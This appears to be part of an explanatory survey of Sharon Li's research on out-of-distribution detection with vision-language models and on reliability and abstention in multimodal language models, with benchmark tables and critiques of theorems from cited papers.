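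*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 25.40% for NegLabel on the ImageNet benchmark. The benefit depends on whether the words NegLabel picks suit the task. De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel lowered MCM's FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. NegLabel picked nearly the same words each time, with at least 89.5% overlap. The CIFAR-100 result is not robust, since Hu and colleagues found NegLabel ahead of MCM there, but the MNIST result is too large to dismiss.

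Later work has tried to choose better negative labels. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces NegLabel's rule of thumb with a correction for unreliable negatives, and Hu and colleagues list its FPR95 as 22.33%. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues use a multimodal language model to propose the labels, with the help of generated pictures. Their FPR95 averaged 1.43% over four ID datasets (birds, cars, food and pets), against 5.84% for MCM. MS, which needs no extra words or models, averaged 1.59%, so the more elaborate procedure gains very little on narrow subjects like these.

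### The gap between text and image prototypes

All these methods represent each class with a text vector. Hu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because a text vector represents the images of its class poorly. CLIP's text and image vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

Their first theorem describes the best possible prototypes. Suppose that labelled images are available, with unit vectors $z_i$ and labels $y_i$, and that a classifier compares them with one unit vector $w_y$ per class. The prototypes that minimise the usual classification loss satisfy

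$$w_y^* \;\propto\; \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} (1 - \pi_{iy})\, z_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i \neq y} \pi_{iy}\, z_i,$$

where $\pi_{iy}$ is the probability of class $y$ that the classifier gives image $i$. Each prototype is a weighted sum of its own class's images minus a weighted sum of the others, and the images that the classifier gets wrong have the largest weights. It follows that $w_y^*$ lies in the span of the image vectors, the subspace $\mathcal{S}$ that their combinations can reach.

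The second theorem compares this prototype with the text vector $r_y$. Split $r_y$ into a part inside $\mathcal{S}$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the inside part, $P_{\mathcal{S}}\,r_y$, can line up with $w_y^*$, which gives

$$\lVert r_y - w_y^* \rVert^2 \;=\; 2 - 2\,(P_{\mathcal{S}}\, r_y)\cdot w_y^* \;\geq\; 2\,\bigl(1 - \lVert P_{\mathcal{S}}\, r_y \rVert\bigr).$$

For example, if the inside part has length 0.8, the text vector is at least 37° from the best prototype. Hu and colleagues conclude that no rewording of the prompt can remove the gap.

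That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The bound is above zero only if the text vector lies outside $\mathcal{S}$. CLIP-B's vectors have 512 dimensions, so any 512 linearly independent image vectors span the whole space. A dataset as large as ImageNet very probably contains that many, in which case the bound is zero. The gap is real, since a typical similarity of 0.3 between an image and its matching text means an angle of about 73°, but the case for replacing text prototypes rests on the experiments.

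Their method learns image-based prototypes from the unlabelled images that arrive during use. It starts from the text vectors of the class names and of NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels, then handles each new image as follows:

1. It computes the NegLabel score. An image scoring at least 0.95 counts as ID, one scoring at most 0.05 counts as OOD, and anything in between changes nothing.
2. For a presumed ID image, it moves the ID prototypes a small step in the direction that reduces the classification loss, with CLIP's own predicted probabilities in place of a label. For a presumed OOD image, it does the same with the negative prototypes. The steps shrink as more images arrive.
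3. It scores the image with NegLabel's formula, using the updated prototypes.

CLIP's weights never change. Hu and colleagues give a convergence guarantee for the updates, but the proof uses a property of projections onto convex sets, and the unit sphere is not convex. The method still works well in practice. Its average FPR95 on the ImageNet benchmark is 12.79%, about half of NegLabel's, and the largest improvement is on Textures, from 43.56% to 17.12%. When all the OOD images arrived before any ID image, the average rose only to 13.75%.

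### The best results and the information behind them

The table gives FPR95 percentages on the ImageNet benchmark with CLIP-B. Most come from Hu and colleagues, whose figure for MCM is slightly higher than the 42.74% originally reported. The methods use different information, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Method | Information beyond the class names | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 43.93 |
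| GL-MCM | None | 35.06 |
| CoOp with MCM | 16 labelled images per class | 37.74 |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 16 labelled images per class | 28.66 |
| Hu and colleagues, class names only | Unlabelled test images | 30.48 |
| NegLabel | 10,000 negative labels | 25.40 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | Negative labels, unlabelled test images | 18.92 |
| Hu and colleagues, full method | Negative labels, unlabelled test images | 12.79 |
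| CoEvo | Negative labels, unlabelled test images | 10.22 |

GL-MCM gets 35.06% without training, so LoCoOp's prompts account for only about six points of its lead over MCM. AdaNeg (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) builds its negative prototypes from stored test images. CoEvo, introduced in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has the lowest FPR95 in the table. Like AdaNeg, it stores confident test images, but after each image it judges to be OOD, it also adds the five words closest to that image as new negative labels. Updating only the words gave an FPR95 of 21.77% and updating only the stored images gave 17.41%, both higher than updating the two together. Hu and colleagues get 10.16%, nearly the same as the full CoEvo method, when they start from trained prompts.

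The last three methods in the table learn from the same OOD images that they are trying to detect. This is legitimate because they never see a label, but the benchmark favors them by supplying thousands of OOD images from a single collection. In real use, the unknowns may be rare and varied. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of rarity with ImageNet as the ID set and SUN as the OOD set. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, CoEvo had an FPR95 of 5.27%, compared with 21.55% for NegLabel. With 100 ID images for every OOD image, the figures were 14.77% and 19.69%, so CoEvo's lead fell from about 16 percentage points to about 5.

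Unknown classes that resemble known ones remain difficult to detect. On OpenOOD's near-OOD images, CoEvo has an FPR95 of 64.64% and the method of Hu and colleagues has one of 52.86%. In September 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, made up of 655 OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. ImageNet mislabels these images. For example, it labels a Denison barb, a small fish, as an electric ray. Annotators checked that each picture shows an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. No combination of model and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. With CLIP-B, the best score without negative labels accepted 87.0% of the images. The set is hard by design, because every picture in it had already misled a human labeller. The tests did not include CoEvo or the method of Hu and colleagues.

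### Medical images

Medical images are a useful test because their unknowns are often subtle. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, evaluated several CLIP-like models trained on medical images and text, and compared detection methods on three of them. One test used photographs of the retina, with healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the known classes and glaucoma and macular degeneration as the unknowns. The others used chest X-rays and lung tissue. MCM detected unseen diseases little better than chance, with AUROCs between 53.7% and 55.9%. CoOp, using 50 labelled images per class, raised the AUROCs to between 67.2% and 76.4%.

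However, fine-tuning did not help everywhere, and no method was best on every kind of OOD image. On the chest X-ray task, LoCoOp lowered the AUROC for detecting ImageNet photographs from 62.9% to 45.7%. A photograph was then slightly more likely than an X-ray to get the higher in-distribution score.

In a newer comparison on medical images, *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tests its own detector, which fits a Gaussian to image features and text similarities from several layers of the model, using unlabelled ID images. On near-OOD tissue images with one of the paper's two medical models, this detector reached an AUROC of 87.54%, compared with 80.48% for a Mahalanobis score on image features alone and 47.25% for MCM. The comparison is unfair to MCM because the task has only one known class, which the prompts describe with ten synonyms, so MCM measures how far one synonym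 stands out from the other nine.

The chest X-rays, where the known classes are normal lungs and pneumonia, are a fairer test. Some of the OOD images show other findings, so the test is close to the unseen disease in Li's 2021 essay. With one prompt per class, MCM had an AUROC of about 54% with either model. Voyager, the detector from *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), scored between 52% and 58%. It learns which of the model's layers to use from a few labelled images and from outlier pictures from the web. CLASP had the best result of any detector, at 66.44%.

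## Reliability in multimodal models that generate text

MCM and the detectors that followed it compare an image with a list of class names. A multimodal large language model (MLLM) instead takes an image and a written question and replies in free text, so a user who shows it the aeroplane and asks what it is may get the answer "an aeroplane". Without a list of classes, there are no class scores to which a detector could apply a threshold.

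"Unknown" therefore needs a new meaning, and papers Li has co-authored since 2024 use two. In the first, a question is unknown if it is unsolvable, meaning it has no valid answer, and the model should decline it. In the second, an input is unknown if it is unlike the data from instruction tuning, the training stage in which an MLLM learns to answer questions about images. Such an input, for example an unusual photograph or a familiar question in Arabic, usually still has a good answer, which the model should try to find.

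### Questions with no right answer

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether MLLMs decline multiple-choice questions that they cannot answer correctly. Li is one of the ten authors, who describe the task as an extension of OOD detection. The figures below come from the version published at the ACL conference in 2025. It covers three kinds of problem:

- **Absent answer.** A photograph shows three cows, the question is how many there are, and the options are two, four and eight.
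- **Incompatible answers.** The photograph and question are the same, but the options are "doctor", "chef" and "pilot".
- **Incompatible image.** The question is which cow is closest to the fence, and the photograph shows an empty kitchen. "How many cows are there?" would not work here, because "none" would be correct, so the benchmark leaves out questions of that type.

Miyai and colleagues started with MMBench, an existing test with 1,164 questions about images. They removed the 13% that a model could answer without the image. To make the rest unsolvable, they deleted the right option or swapped in the options or image from another question, then checked the results by hand. For instance, they dropped one question about how some people were related because, after they deleted "friends", the option "colleagues" was still too close to the right answer. The final set has 820 questions with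 an absent answer, 919 with incompatible answers and 356 with an incompatible image.

The main measure is dual accuracy. A model gets credit only if it answers the ordinary version of a question correctly and declines the unsolvable version, and it must do both with the options in every rotated order. A model that always answers or always refuses scores zero. The table gives percentages for the absent-answer questions. The first column of figures is accuracy on the ordinary questions, and the others are dual accuracy with no hint, with "None of the above" as an extra option, and with an instruction to choose it if every other option is wrong.

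| Model | Ordinary accuracy | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 |

A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on unsolvable ones, and the correlation across models never exceeded 0.39. The large gap that Miyai and colleagues report between open and closed models applies mainly to the smaller open models. With the instruction, InternVL2-40B beat GPT-4o on all three kinds of problem.

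They go too far in concluding that a model which picks an answer to an unsolvable question does not truly understand it. CogVLM2 never got credit without a hint, yet it reached 46.1% when "None of the above" was an option. It must have recognized that many of the option lists were wrong, and without a hint it probably kept to the usual format of picking one of the choices.

Miyai and colleagues tested whether the errors came from vision or language by putting the correct answer in the prompt ("The answer is three") and asking for the option that matched it. GPT-4o usually chose "None of the above", so its errors on the full task probably came from misreading images. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often failed even when given the answer. Asking it to reason step by step raised its dual accuracy on absent answers from 4.5% to 37.9%. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its answers raised the share of unsolvable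 questions it declined from 52.3% to 75.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 80.2% to 69.8%.

### Newer tests of abstention

The models in that table are now old. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested sixteen models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on simulated videos of moving objects. The benchmark has 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable case. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable video lacks the necessary evidence. For example, a wall hides a collision, or the clip stops before a tumbling die comes to rest. In the other half, the video is complete but the question is faulty; it might mention a ball of a colour that never appears.

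Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable cases by the difference between two abstention rates:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\; a_{\text{unanswerable}} - a_{\text{answerable}})$$

Like dual accuracy, it is zero for a model that always answers or always abstains. All figures below except PECS are percentages. In the guided condition, the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

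| Model | Abstained when unanswerable, no guidance | Same, guided | PECS, no guidance | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 | 64 | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 83 | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 78 | 0.292 | 0.467 |

Newer models still rarely abstain unprompted, but a single instruction changes their behaviour greatly, and for these three it left accuracy almost unchanged. Without the instruction, a best guess about where a die will land is not clearly a mistake, but describing things that the video does not show is harder to excuse. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 failures to abstain by each of six models and found such descriptions in 87–99% of them.

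They also looked for signs of uncertainty in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. A linear classifier trained on these states distinguished answerable from unanswerable videos, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on types of video it had not trained on. This figure is slightly optimistic because they used the test labels to choose the best layer. Still, the result suggests that a detector using an MLLM's internal features, as the Mahalanobis score does for classifiers, could catch some unanswerable questions that the model answers.

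### Effective mutual information

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, take up inputs that differ from the tuning data. Li is the corresponding author. The paper, from the ICML conference, proposes a measure of how well a model's responses fit the queries it receives. It builds on mutual information, the amount that a query $x$ reveals about a response $y$:

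$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}\right]$$

Effective mutual information (EMI) compares the model's responses $\hat{Y}$ with reference answers $Y$:

$$\text{EMI} = I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(X;Y)$$

Subtracting the information in the reference answers makes scores on different subjects comparable. Suppose a general test has four equally common questions with four different answers, so that the reference answers share 2 bits of information with the questions. A model that gives one response to two of the questions and another response to the other two shares only 1 bit, so its EMI is −1. On a specialist test with only two such questions, a perfect model also shares 1 bit, but so do the reference answers, so its EMI is 0. Mutual information alone would rate the two models equally.

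However, EMI does not measure whether responses are correct. A model that gave a different wrong answer to each of the four questions would also have an EMI of 0, because mutual information reflects only whether responses vary with the question. Oh and colleagues prove a link between EMI and an average preference score, which measures how much better the model's response is than the reference. The link requires the model's responses and the reference responses to have nearly the same distribution, which excludes the model that is always wrong. If $\delta$ bounds the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions (a standard measure of how much they differ), EMI and the preference score differ by at most $\delta + 4.4\,\delta^{1/8}$. This guarantee is weak, since even a $\delta$ of 0.01 allows a difference of about 2.5.

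Their main result limits how much EMI can fall between familiar data $P$ and shifted data $Q$. In its simpler form,

$$\text{EMI}_P - \text{EMI}_Q \;\leq\; \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D(P_v, Q_v)} + \sqrt{D(P_t, Q_t)}\right) + 8\,\Delta^{1/4}.$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The subscripts $v$ and $t$ stand for images and text. $\hat{H}$ depends on how unpredictable the answers can be, and $\Delta$ depends on how far the model's overall mix of responses is from that of the reference answers. Image shift and text shift add together, and a larger shift allows a larger loss but does not guarantee it.

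The simpler bound assumes that each question comes with the same distribution of images in $P$ and $Q$, and each image with the same distribution of questions. Oh and colleagues present a shift in images alone as a special case, but their assumption rules it out, because if every question is as common as before and comes with the same images, the overall distribution of images cannot have changed. A more general theorem drops the assumption and adds terms for changes in how images, questions and answers relate to each other. It supports the same broad conclusion, although the experiments use the simpler bound.

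These experiments cover four models, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA v1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, under 61 shifts. Thirty-four shifts are synthetic and combine blurred or frosted images with typing errors or replaced words. The other 27 are natural and combine three sets of increasingly unusual photographs with translations into six languages. A model's win rate is how often GPT-4 judged its response better than a reference.

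| Correlation | Synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| EMI with win rate (range over four models) | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Fall in EMI with its upper bound (all models together) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Neither mutual information nor the divergences can be computed exactly for images and text, so Oh and colleagues estimated them with neural networks. For natural shifts, the correlation between the fall in EMI and its bound ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the estimator. Even at the 0.57 in the table, the bound accounts for only about a third of the variation.

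EMI and its bound also describe whole datasets. A hospital could use them to predict whether a model's answers will be worse on the hospital's scans than on everyday photographs, but not to decide which scans to refer to a doctor.

### Training a model to discard irrelevant detail

Oh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, try to make the loss of quality smaller. (The second author is Jiatong Li; Sharon Li is the last.) Their method, Vittle, follows the information bottleneck principle. For a query $X$, a desired answer $Y$ and the model's internal representation $Z$, training should maximise

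$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

so that $Z$ keeps what the answer requires and loses other details of the query, such as a typing error or frost on the picture. These quantities are too hard to compute directly, so Vittle optimises an approximation. It adds a small network three-quarters of the way through the language model, after layer 24 of 32, which works as follows:

1. For each token (a piece of text or of the image), the network converts the internal vector $z$ into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every component.
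2. It draws a random vector $\tilde{z}$ from the Gaussian distribution with these values.
3. The remaining layers receive a mixture of $z$ and $\tilde{z}$. The share of $\tilde{z}$ rises to one half during training and stays there when the model is in use.

Training rewards correct answers and penalises each component by $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. The penalty is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, which makes $\tilde{z}$ pure noise. Keeping any information about the query is therefore penalised, so training favours keeping only what improves the answer. But the original vector still makes up half of the mixture, so Vittle discourages irrelevant detail without strictly limiting it. A second version learns the penalty's target mean and variance instead of fixing them at 0 and 1.

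Oh and colleagues tested Vittle on 45 datasets. Thirty-one have open-ended questions, ten test whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, and four are standard multiple-choice tests. The next table gives average scores from a GPT-4o judge on one open-ended set and 27 altered versions of it, with LLaVA v1.5 7B as the underlying model.

| Input | Standard tuning | Vittle, fixed | Vittle, learned |
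|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Altered images | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Altered text | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |

The gains on altered inputs are small, at most 2.1 points, and both versions do slightly worse on unaltered inputs. With both image and text altered, the standard model loses 15.5 points and the fixed version loses 11.7, but 1.7 points of that 3.8-point difference come from the fixed version's lower starting score. The learned version raises scores on three sets of unusual real-world questions, from 51.6 to 54.6, 156.9 to 168.8 and 60.0 to 60.4. The multiple-choice average barely changes (50.9% to 51.1%). Training takes about 20% longer and answering about 2% longer.

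Vittle's results also provide a check on EMI as a measure of robustness. On the altered inputs, EMI fell by an average of 0.026 with standard tuning, 0.025 with the fixed version of Vittle and 0.021 with the learned version. Yet the fixed version scored best on those inputs, so the version with the smaller fall in EMI was not the more robust of the two. Vittle makes answers steadier when the input changes, but neither version learns to abstain.

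### Li's views and current research

Li herself emphasizes abstention more than Vittle does. In a spring 2024 interview with *L&S Magazine*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison publication, she again described models that abstain when they encounter something new as the central theme of her research. The magazine paraphrased her as saying that progress on image classifiers does not simply carry over to language models, whose training data is often proprietary. "That makes research harder, determining what the model doesn't know," Li said. She added that internet data may already contain misinformation, and called on companies to be more open about their data and how they check it.

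Undisclosed training data is a bigger obstacle here than it was for MCM, where the user's list defines what is unknown. The two papers by Oh and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using open models and defining "in-distribution" by the instruction-tuning data alone. This definition leaves out the much larger body of text the language model was first trained on. The tests of unsolvable questions don't require knowing the training data, but they cover only questions that nobody could answer properly, not facts that a particular model has never learned.

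Li also has funding from Schmidt Sciences for a project on formal confidence guarantees for the output of language models. The funder says the project will use conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels, such as "cat or dog". Researchers use held-out examples to choose how large the sets must be to contain the right label, say, 90% of the time, and the same rate then holds on average for new inputs. A suitable set is much harder to construct for a language model, because it can produce a practically unlimited number of answers. The standard guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, so it would need to be extended to cover OOD inputs. This assumption is close to the closed-world assumption that Li has criticised.

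Li's description of her research has also changed. Around the end of 2024, her University of Wisconsin-Madison page still listed "handling out-of-distribution data" among her aims, along with work on large language models and MLLMs. By late 2025, she described her group on her homepage as working towards language-model systems that are "reliable by design", with behaviour that people can rigorously understand. She listed three areas: systems of interacting language models, including how to quantify their uncertainty; detecting hallucinations, deception and unfaithful reasoning while a model runs; and better methods of training models after their initial training. The new description did not mention out-of-distribution data or images.
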